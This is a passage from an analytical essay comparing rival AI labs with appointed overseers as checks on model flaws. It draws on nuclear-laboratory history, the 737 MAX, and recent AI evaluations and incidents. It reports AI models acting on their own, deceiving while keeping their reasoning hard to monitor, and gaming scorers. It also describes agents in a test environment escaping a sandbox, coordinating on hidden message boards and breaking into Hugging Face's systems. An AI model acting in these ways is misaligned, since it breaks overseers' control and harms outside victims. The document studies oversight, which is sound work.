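It is less clear how much of this was news to the company that built the model. The weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's own research priorities, OpenAI wrote, and its own tests had already shown its reasoning models to be stronger. It called a few areas less conventional, including whistleblowing and odd spiritual talk. Anthropic knew to look there because it had first seen those behaviors in Claude. Claude had reported supposed wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked, and Anthropic found that all the OpenAI models it checked occasionally did the same. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 was running a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters when the board tried to restore the luxury hotels' larger share. A developer that has found a fault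 in its own model is well placed to recognize it in others, and an overseer with only one developer to watch would have fewer such leads.

OpenAI found that when o3 planned to lie, its written reasoning was usually explicit about it. Opus 4 often seemed to avoid words associated with deception even when it was deceiving, which would make its reasoning harder to monitor. The companies' models also failed in different ways. In a test that required models to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away answers, Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority but tended to accept claims that the rules had changed mid-conversation, while o3 had the opposite weakness. Anthropic said the results gave it new evidence on alignment, robustness and instruction following, but did not say which findings had surprised it.

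The exercise may have done more to disclose problems than to discover them. OpenAI may well have known that GPT-4.1 would explain how to weaponize anthrax to someone who claimed to be doing a security assessment. Once Anthropic published this, OpenAI's customers and regulators could know it too. In a consolidated program, outsiders might never learn of a similar finding by an internal team.

The tests also fitted the testers' own models better than their competitor's. Anthropic had built its testing software around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly for that reason. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models. Its automatic grader also tended to mark tactful refusals as failures, and did so more often with the Claude models. Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons.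 An overseer attached permanently to one program would have time to learn how that program's models work, but a rival on a short visit does not.

### The attempt to repeat it

*OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, still hoped that joint testing would become regular.

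OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models. In September 2026, Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described a legally binding agreement, still under negotiation, under which each company would test the other's commercial models through the public interface and keep none of the data. Mint was relaying The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, which placed the effort before the year's run of cybersecurity incidents and refers to the deal in the past tense in its headline. Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a podcast summary, reported that the talks had reached the contract stage and that the companies then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. The accounts differ on the status of the talks, but none describes any new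 tests.

Ehsan, an investment writer, offers some guesses about why such deals fail. A tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also be damaging evidence in court if the company released the model anyway. The reported ban on keeping data suggests that the companies had the risk of imitation in mind.

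Elon Musk proposed a broader arrangement at a conference that month, in which his company xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies would let competitors test their models before release. La Tercera reported that, by Musk's own account, the other labs had not accepted. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, but that work may not have included testing each other's models.

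This history complicates Hadshar and Davidson's argument. The clearest case of rivals examining each other depended on a voluntary agreement that either company could abandon, so it too was a matter of policy. If Ehsan's guesses are right, the reason to stop was the need to survive competition.

However, rivals can be a useful check without examining each other. In late 2026, Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often different companies' models cheat by exploiting gaps in how a task is scored. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported that the rates over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was at 4.1% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control.

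If Gemini 3.8 Flash had been the only model in the country, its developer could have said that capable models simply behave this way, and an appointed overseer would have had trouble disproving it. The 0.8% score shows that a developer can do much better, at least on this test. An overseer in a consolidated program could compare a new model only with the program's earlier ones, or with foreign models if it could get them.

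### Selective criticism, no duty to look, and haste

No law requires a competitor to look for flaws in another developer's model. The earlier calculation assumed that all four rivals examined the model. Suppose instead that each examines it only one time in five and, when it does, finds the flaw half the time. Together they would catch about a third of the flaws that the developer had missed. One equally skilled overseer, required to look every time, would catch half. The rivals would do better only if each looked at least about one time in three, and they still could not examine models kept in-house.

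When competitors do examine each other's products, they choose what to look at, and they have little reason to publicize a fault that their own products share. This problem remains when they cooperate, and cooperation may also soften their criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, and each thanked the other in its report. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could keep smaller firms out of the market without improving safety much. An appointed overseer can also be selective, but Congress could at least specify what the overseer must examine.

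The most serious charge against rivalry is that competing companies test their own products less carefully. The public evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations against one company, and even if true they would not prove that competition was the cause. If they are true and competition was the cause, rivals would have to find more errors just to make up for those that rivalry had caused.

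There is some evidence that companies also compete to look careful. In September 2026 Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without the developer's editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. But on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR had employee-level access and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). OpenAI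 later signed agreements with four evaluators, but it also had commitments to keep under the White House accord, so competition does not fully explain the agreements.

Rivalry made those negotiations harder too. According to The Indian Express, the companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab might carry its secrets to another, and the two sides discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Either measure would make the evaluators less useful, and the second would stop them from comparing labs from the inside. A consolidated program would have no domestic competitors, so it could in principle let one team of evaluators see everything, although foreign espionage would still be a risk.

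## The view that a single program needs rival teams inside it

A government that merged AI development could still keep several teams under one authority, each with the skill and some reason to find the others' mistakes. People who take this view can agree with Hadshar and Davidson that rivals are valuable and still want a single program, as long as it keeps some rivalry.

### A network, a shared base model or two labs

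*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio 2023) described the loosest arrangement. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wanted a group of democracies to set up a network of labs that would build AI to defend people against rogue systems. The labs would be independent nonprofits funded mostly by governments. An umbrella organization would coordinate them, set common safety standards and perhaps pool some of their funds and computing power. The labs would keep much of their research secret from the public but share it with each other.

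Bengio expected research to go better if each group pursued its own approach and shared its findings, a mixture of mild competition and cooperation that he called "coopetition". The network was also insurance. If one lab accidentally built a rogue AI, the others would have systems about as capable to use against it, which they would not have if that lab were far ahead of the rest. Similarly, he wanted the labs to be independent of governments because one strong authority over all of them would be a single point of failure.

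Bengio's plan was for defense in case regulation failed, and the labs would have worked alongside private companies, so applying it to error checking in a consolidated program is an inference. The sharing he wanted would also make the labs more alike. If they all used the same code and the umbrella organization's tests, a fault in either would reach every lab, and they might all overlook it. The plan also assumes that if one AI went rogue, the others could contain it, which nobody has shown.

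Another design, from online discussion of a single Western project, would divide the work by stage. A government-backed project would do all the pre-training and test the models for catastrophic risks. It would do only the post-training needed for those jobs, including turning models into agents for AI research. More than five private companies would then fine-tune the models, build products, sell access and assess the safety of particular uses. The project could sell nothing, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend the profits on lobbying. No Western competitor could race it, because only the project could increase the computing power used in pre-training. The person who suggested this said more work was needed to see whether such limits on the project's power would hold.

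The companies would use the model in ways the project had never considered, and their customers would complain to them when it failed. But every company would start from the same base model, so none could show that a fault was avoidable by pointing to a model trained differently. The companies would also find some faults too late. The hypothetical model from the first section, which loosens software tests, does its damage inside the project, where staff use it to write the software for its successor before any outside company has seen it. And a company that found an embarrassing fault would still need the project's permission to use the next model, so somebody would have to guarantee critics equal access.

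A program could instead pay two complete labs to build frontier models. The nearest published plan is probably Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative proposal for a project run by a coalition of democracies. The project would contract development to "one or more" companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a second lab would be allowed but not required. Member countries would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The choice of lab would need a two-thirds majority of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could not choose alone. Most of the plan's other checks also let countries restrain each other. For example, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centers.

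Adding a second lab slows a program down. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power behind the largest training run grows fourfold every year. If a program splits its computing evenly between two labs, neither can do a run more than half as large as a single lab could have done, which is a delay of about six months. If the main lab keeps 80%, it is delayed by only about two months, but the second lab has a quarter as much computing and stays about a year behind it. The second lab could still look for faults in the main lab's models, but it would have less experience of the problems that appear only in the most capable ones. Leaders who wanted to win a race would be tempted to keep the second lab small.

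### Parallel methods in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a single program, pursued several methods at once. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that a bomb needs, and in 1942 nobody knew the best way to separate it. The project tried electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, and built reactors to make plutonium as an alternative. Its managers dropped the centrifuges late in 1942 and added thermal diffusion in 1944. By 1945 the three surviving processes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were working as stages of one production line.

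This duplication protected the project against choosing the wrong method, but the teams did little to check each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the sites apart for secrecy and told workers only what their own jobs required. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, later recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found workers handling uranium in ways that could have caused an accidental chain reaction once the material was more enriched. Because of the secrecy, nobody had told them about the danger.

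Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs. A gun design fires one piece of material into another, while an implosion design uses explosives to squeeze the material from all sides. The gun was much simpler, and the laboratory at first expected to use it for both uranium and plutonium, while a small group led by Seth Neddermeyer studied implosion. In the spring of 1944 Segrè's group found that atoms in the first plutonium from a reactor split spontaneously far more often than those in earlier samples from a cyclotron, because the reactor had produced more of an unwanted isotope. The extra neutrons would start the reaction before the gun had finished bringing the pieces together, and the bomb would fizzle. In July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun, and Robert Oppenheimer, its director, reorganized much of the staff around implosion. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb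 a year later.

Segrè's group, which worked for the same director as the gun's designers, found the flaw. The implosion group did not, but its design mattered because it gave Oppenheimer something to switch to. Without it, he could only have given up on plutonium, for which the government was building huge reactors, or hoped that the measurements were wrong. An AI program might face a similar choice if an overseer showed that its method of making models safe did not work. If another team was already working on a different method, the program's leaders would find it easier to accept the bad news.

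Segrè's result was also unusually hard to dispute because it was a physical measurement of the actual material, other physicists could check it, and everybody agreed on what it meant for the gun. Evidence that an AI model is unsafe is seldom that clear, so leaders who dislike it can dispute it more easily.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

The United States founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, largely because the physicist Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Three years later the Soviet Union, which had no tradition of competition between firms, also founded a second weapons laboratory.

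The dates cast doubt on a view that Washington Monthly attributes to historians, that the rancor between the American laboratories was probably worthwhile because competition produced the hydrogen bomb sooner. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, about two months after Livermore opened, and Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in 1953, fizzled. The threat of a competitor may have hurried Los Alamos, but the compact warhead that Livermore later designed for the Polaris submarine missile is better evidence that the rivalry was useful. Livermore needed several years, and several failures, to become a serious competitor. A second AI lab starting from nothing might need a long time too, although a merger of existing companies could start with two experienced labs.

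Los Alamos and Livermore had almost the same job but went about it differently. Francis (1995), in *Warhead politics*, a doctoral thesis on their joint history, attributed their strategies to military demand, congressional support for competition, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and Livermore's position as the second lab. Livermore had to offer something Los Alamos did not to justify its existence.

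The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study ordered by Congress, describes how this contest worked at the laboratories that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees. During the Cold War, Livermore and Los Alamos competed intensely to design each new weapon, and each worked with its own branch of Sandia, a third laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts. A nuclear test then showed whether the design worked, and the results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions. When tests were available, the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now.

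The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so expert review has had to do more of the work. The laboratories use four main kinds:

| Kind of review | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional peer review | Experts who could have done the work but did not | Check a particular design, calculation or experiment |
| Independent assessment | A team from each laboratory | Judge the condition of a type of weapon for the annual report |
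| Red team | Staff from all three laboratories | Look for serious flaws in the annual assessments |
| Outside expert review | Cleared specialists, often from other fields | Examine some technical part of the work |

Every year, teams at the laboratories assess each type of weapon in the stockpile, using inspections of stored weapons, experiments, records of old nuclear tests and computer simulations. Since 2003 the law has required a red team to challenge the assessments. The laboratory directors consider the red team's reports and write to the president about the readiness of the weapons. The red team can inspect and criticize but has no veto, and the directors decide how much of its criticism to accept.

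The laboratories often express their confidence in a weapon as a ratio, Q = M/U, where M is the margin by which some critical stage of the weapon exceeds the minimum it needs to work, and U is the uncertainty in that margin. If a component delivers 20% more than the minimum and Los Alamos puts the uncertainty at 10 percentage points, the ratio is a comfortable 2. If Livermore's simulation suggests 25 points, the ratio falls to 0.8, and the component might fail. Both laboratories accept the formula, so they would argue about the uncertainty, which depends heavily on expert judgment. An outside auditor could check the division, but only somebody who can design a warhead could judge whether 10 points is too optimistic.

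Inspections of stored weapons sometimes turn up a defect. Managers at the laboratory responsible for the weapon handle minor, isolated problems themselves. If a problem's effect or remedy is unclear, they ask colleagues who did not work on the weapon to review it, and if the consequences might be serious, they bring in the other laboratory. This saves the other laboratory's time, but it lets the managers decide whether their competitor will examine a defect in their weapon.

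Much of what the laboratories have found in each other's work is classified, but one public example is a false alarm. According to Washington Monthly, Livermore examined Los Alamos's W88 warhead as the Cold War was ending, mistakenly judged it unsafe and recommended that the government not build it. Los Alamos was offended, and the government built the W88 anyway. If Livermore had held a veto, its mistake might have stopped a sound design.

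A competitor's warning is hard to interpret because the competitor may gain from it. Suppose that one design in ten has a serious flaw, and that a rival lab warns against 80% of the flawed designs and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 designs, it would warn against eight flawed ones and 18 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct. The government would be foolish to ignore the warnings, which cover eight of the ten flawed designs, but it could not simply obey them. It would need some way to settle each dispute, such as a test or a body of experts with no stake in either design, so an appointed overseer and a rival lab would be more useful together than either would be alone.

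The National Academies' committee judged peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust". It concluded that independent teams using different methods were valuable, and urged Los Alamos and Livermore to keep separate design capabilities so they could go on reviewing each other. It also found that, outside the major reviews, neither laboratory had written rules on when a review was needed, who should take part or what to do about the findings. The favorable verdict calls for some caution because the NNSA sponsored the study, committee members had various connections with the laboratories, and the laboratories chose the speakers who briefed them. Without nuclear tests, the committee also could not count the errors that reviewers had missed.

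The committee was much more worried about the lack of design competition. It distinguished competition, which encourages teams to push the limits, from peer review, which checks the quality of work. The laboratories had held no full competition since 1992, and within about a decade nobody on their staffs would have hands-on experience of designing and testing a nuclear explosive. The committee proposed new contests in which teams would design and build prototypes that would never enter the stockpile. Reviewers count as peers only if they could do the work themselves, and people lose that ability without practice. In a consolidated AI program, a second lab that only reviewed models would gradually become less able to review them, so it would have to keep training its own models, at considerable expense.

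The laboratories' best-known contest since nuclear testing ended was for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design they would have to certify without a nuclear explosion. The government chose Livermore's design, and Livermore's team planned to include the better technical features of the Los Alamos proposal, according to World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead*. Congress later cut off the money, and the warhead was never built. A National Academies committee found that the contest had produced innovative designs but also deep resentment. The experts had no chance to criticize each other's ideas or answer criticism before the teams presented their final designs to the NNSA and potential users. The committee recommended written requirements and selection criteria before work begins, and a round of mutual review before anyone outside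 the NNSA sees the results. The government got competition but little error checking, and the same could easily happen in an AI program that gave each lab a deadline and picked the better model.

### The aluminum tubes

Rival teams can also find an error without getting anyone to correct it. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorize war, the US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs in about three weeks. Iraq had been trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and several other agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and the estimate presented them as important evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

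The Department of Energy employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, and its analysts thought the tubes were probably for something else, most likely ordinary artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program at all. Both dissents appeared in the estimate, but its main judgment followed the majority. The public version stated that some specialists disagreed but did not identify them as the government's own centrifuge experts. After the invasion, American investigators found no nuclear program under way and concluded the tubes had been for rockets.

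The Energy Department had the right expertise and its own laboratories, and it was free to record its view. But the estimate gave the most weight to the number of agencies on each side, although most of them knew much less about centrifuges. The department also weakened its own case by agreeing, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program, so readers could treat the tubes as a technical detail. The Army's experts on foreign weapons, who should have recognized rocket parts, made things worse by wrongly advising that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets.

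The process also favored one of the competitors, the CIA. George Tenet ran that agency and, as director of central intelligence, also led the whole group of agencies. The council that prepared the estimate reported to him. The equivalent in a consolidated AI program with two labs would be letting the head of one lab write the program's official summary of their disagreements. Congress separated Tenet's two jobs in 2004.

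The people who received the estimate had little reason to look for the dissents. In September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for" nuclear programs. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, cited the tubes at the United Nations in his case against Iraq. He acknowledged that experts disagreed, and his own department's bureau was among the doubters. The dissenters had done what a rival team should do, but nobody with the authority to act wanted the question reopened, and no easy test would have settled it before the war.

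### Budgets, tools and customers

A rival team benefits from a separate budget only if the people it criticizes do not control the money. Livermore and Los Alamos depended on the same federal agency, but neither director set the other's budget, and Congress supported the competition. The Energy and State Departments also paid their own analysts in 2002, which helps explain why both could dissent in writing. In a consolidated AI program, the director would presumably want to divide the money between the labs. Congress could protect the second lab by giving it a separate appropriation, although a later Congress could withdraw that funding.

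The second lab would also have to stay open after losing a contest. The government kept both weapons laboratories open whichever one won, and the National Academies' committee noted that the government occasionally gave the winner's design to the other laboratory to even out the workload. An AI program that closed the losing lab would get one good comparison, but the winner would have no rival for the next model. Two labs that both expected to stay open might learn to go easy on each other, so the program would need to reward them for finding each other's faults.

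Separate tools are harder to preserve, because sharing them saves money. Even in the Cold War, the two weapons teams relied on a single Sandia group for radar and another for neutron generators, according to the National Academies. A competition between warheads that used the same radar would not expose a fault in it. Two AI labs in one program would probably share data centers and security software, and the director would ask why they should not also share training data, grading software and safety tests. Each merger would look sensible by itself. In the invented case from the first section, a second lab with its own grader could have trained a model that left the software tests alone, and comparing the two models might have led someone to the bug. If both labs used the same grader, both models would probably learn to cheat.

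The program would also need a customer who wanted to hear about faults. The armed forces needed warheads that worked, and before 1992 a test could embarrass whichever laboratory had been wrong. In 2002, by contrast, the White House had already argued publicly for its conclusion. An AI program's customer would probably be the president or the official in charge of the program. If that person mainly wanted to stay ahead of China, the lab that promised the fastest progress would have an advantage over the lab that found a problem. Following the National Academies' recommendations for warhead contests would help. The customer would have to write down in advance what counted as a good model, including its behavior in safety tests, and the labs would have to review each other's models before the customer chose one.

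### The objection to nuclear analogies

Most of this evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay published in September on the national security website War on the Rocks, that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that the analogy rightly draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But voters elect the president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Congress can impeach a president for misconduct. The executives who decide whether to release an AI model answer to investors and have no democratic mandate.

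She also compares how people control the two technologies. Governments guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by distributing their products quickly and widely. Her example is July's Hugging Face incident, in which the agents were trying to complete a task that its designers had considered impossible. She concludes that nuclear weapons appear to be much easier to control.

Her contrast between presidents and executives would matter less in a consolidated program, because its leaders would answer to elected officials. Her point about wide distribution would also matter less if the program kept its models for government use, though it would still apply to the pre-training design, in which several companies would sell access to the models. Consolidation would make AI development more like nuclear weapons development than it is today, but the remaining differences concern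 the technology and would not disappear when the companies merged.

Her point about control applies to rival labs. Unlike a warhead, a powerful AI agent may act on its own while another laboratory studies it, as AISI discovered when agents in its tests went after real targets. If two labs exchange unreleased models, each has to contain the other's systems as well as its own, and spies have a second place to steal them from. The labs would find more errors, but they would also have more opportunities to cause an accident.

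Other writers object to the Manhattan Project comparison itself. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the atomic project and today's AI development "polar opposites", because the government began and oversaw the first and understood the science involved. A merger could put officials in charge, but most of the expertise would still come from the companies. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, warns more generally that people choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings, such as the nuclear arms race, which the world survived. The story of Los Alamos and Livermore is attractive for the same reason, and the aluminum tubes case is useful partly because it ended badly.

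For rival teams, the greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how they can settle disputes. Weapons designers knew what failure looked like, and for decades they could explode a device to find out who was right. Even now they can compare their simulations with records of more than a thousand American nuclear tests. AI developers have no comparable record for systems more capable than any they have built, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Some weapons have also been in the stockpile for decades, so annual assessments can follow the same design from year to year, while an AI lab may replace its best model within months. Two AI labs would therefore have to review each other's work much faster than the weapons laboratories do, with less evidence to settle disputes.

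## What an overseer can see and what a rival can see

Two labs in one program could review each other's work quickly only if each had access to the other's unreleased models and records. An appointed board would need the same access, which a rival company outside the program almost never gets.

### Levels of access

Access ranges from the product that anyone can buy to the conversations of the people who built it. Each level exposes a different kind of fault:

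| What the checker can inspect | What it can reveal | Rival today | Outside evaluator today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released product, filters on | Bad answers that customers could get | Yes | Yes |
| Released model, some filters off | What the model does without them | By agreement | Often |
| Unreleased models and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Faults that exist before release, and when they appeared | No | Sometimes |
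| The model's unedited written reasoning | Clues to why it took an action | No | Sometimes |
| Weights | Internal activity that researchers can probe directly | Only if the developer publishes them | Rarely |
| Training data, grading code, training records | Where a fault came from | No | Rarely, and for selected runs |
| Logs of internal use, monitoring records, staff | How the developer handles trouble | No | Rarely, and in part |

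Rivals normally have the access described in the first row. OpenAI and Anthropic had the access in the second row when they tested each other's models in 2025. A company can also learn about its competitors from their papers and from employees it hires away from them, though confidentiality agreements limit what those employees may say.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints before release since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer approved what METR could disclose. Apollo Research argues that such non-public information is essential because many risks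 depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, testing a model can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the board of a consolidated program would have access to everything in the table, so in principle an appointed overseer sees far more than any rival.

### The blind auditing game

An experiment that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025 gives some idea of how much the extra access helps. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes how one group built a flaw into a model and other groups, who did not know what the flaw was, tried to find it.

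The builders first trained the model on made-up documents about the quirks of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One invented quirk was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The builders then trained the model to exploit many of these quirks. It also exploited quirks they had left out of this second stage, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from its graders, even when this made the answer worse for the user. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

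Four teams looked for the model's hidden objective, and the three that had its weights and training data found it. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model prompts and read its replies, roughly as a customer could. The successful teams' methods included trick prompts, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features people can interpret.

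Four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The result is persuasive mainly because there is a good explanation for it. The training data contained documents describing the quirks the model exploited.

That explanation also limits what we can conclude about overseers from the game. An accidental flaw has no written description. In the first section's invented case, the bug would appear only in the grader's code and scores, and an auditor would have to think to check them. The teams in the game also had reason to expect that something was wrong, and the builders handed over the relevant data because they wanted a fair contest. The experiment supports the claim that an overseer needs deep access to find the hidden cause of a model's behavior, but it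 is much weaker evidence that an overseer with deep access would succeed.

The fourth team's position resembles a rival's, but a rival usually has an easier task. It wants to know whether a competitor's model behaves badly, and it can often learn that from the public interface, as the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Finding out why the model behaves badly requires more access than the public interface provides.

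### What the regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

An overseer with a legal right to information still has to know what to ask for. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX airliner, it could demand almost anything from Boeing. But it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because the company had more engineers and knew the aircraft better.

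The new version had software called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first described MCAS as working only at high speed and moving the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds and allowed movements of up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS also relied on a single sensor. The FAA specialists who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension, and agreed to leave MCAS out of their report on pilot training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the specialists.

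In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees doing certification work for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it to the agency.

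According to an international review in 2019, separate groups within the FAA had received pieces of information about MCAS, but nobody had put them together. A larger overseer with better access might therefore have made the same mistake if its staff saw the system in parts and only the company's employees understood the whole.

A rival would hardly have done better, because Airbus could not inspect Boeing's software and Boeing had kept MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Competition also gave Boeing a motive to keep quiet, since it was selling the 737 MAX against the Airbus A320neo partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s would need little retraining.

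An AI program would have a similar advantage over its overseer. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reporting rules that specify which tests the technical teams must run. She points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump reversed in January 2025, made companies disclose the results of red-team exercises on their largest models but never specified the tests. A company that had not looked for a problem had nothing to disclose. A list of required tests would help with the dangers its writers had thought of but might miss others. The government can also restrict an overseer's legal right of access. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order limiting the access of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

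### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, we can trace who saw what and when. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit flaws in real software, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its own staff saw the first signs.

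On May 8, during training, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the internal store from which agents installed software. The attempt failed but left a file there. Within a week, agents were leaving each other notes in such files. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the files as a message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

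By July 5, responders knew that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, blocked the routes they had found and restarted the cyber tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

The agents built a new board on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company told the public on July 16. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible but did not know whose they were.

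The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 OpenAI began investigating an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, which at first had no known connection to Hugging Face. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own evidence included the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

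Neither company credits a rival developer or an outside evaluator with discovering the attack in its account. The victim found the attack because it kept records on its own systems. Victims of a consolidated program could do the same, but only after a fault had caused harm outside the program. The same agents had also compromised OpenAI's internal systems, and no outsider could have noticed that.

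Hastings-Woodhouse's reporting rules might not have caught the problem earlier. The attack on Hugging Face began 46 days after the internal team's observation on May 26, so a quarterly report could easily have come too late. A list of dangerous abilities drawn up in advance would probably not have included an improvised message board. Her staff halt depends on front-line staff recognizing an extreme danger, and those on call on June 27 saw no need to stop the run. An overseer reading the incident logs every day would have had a real chance of catching the problem, but only if it took the alert more seriously than OpenAI's own engineers did.

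### What METR and Redwood could learn

OpenAI then invited three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behavior. They worked at OpenAI for six days between July 29 and August 16, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

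They learned things that no rival could have learned from outside. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they cooperated on ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they had found how to generate the secret codes that proved success. But in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the codes, a check that OpenAI had never set up. They seemed to have broken into Hugging Face's systems mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

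OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message boards in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreed questions did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Anyone trying to prevent the next incident would need those answers, and OpenAI was better placed than the investigators to find them because it had the training records. METR has since proposed that investigators be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

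The investigators also depended on OpenAI to select the evidence. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, some of them already in the first set. The larger set changed their understanding. Until the third visit they thought "PHASEONE" was the name of a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

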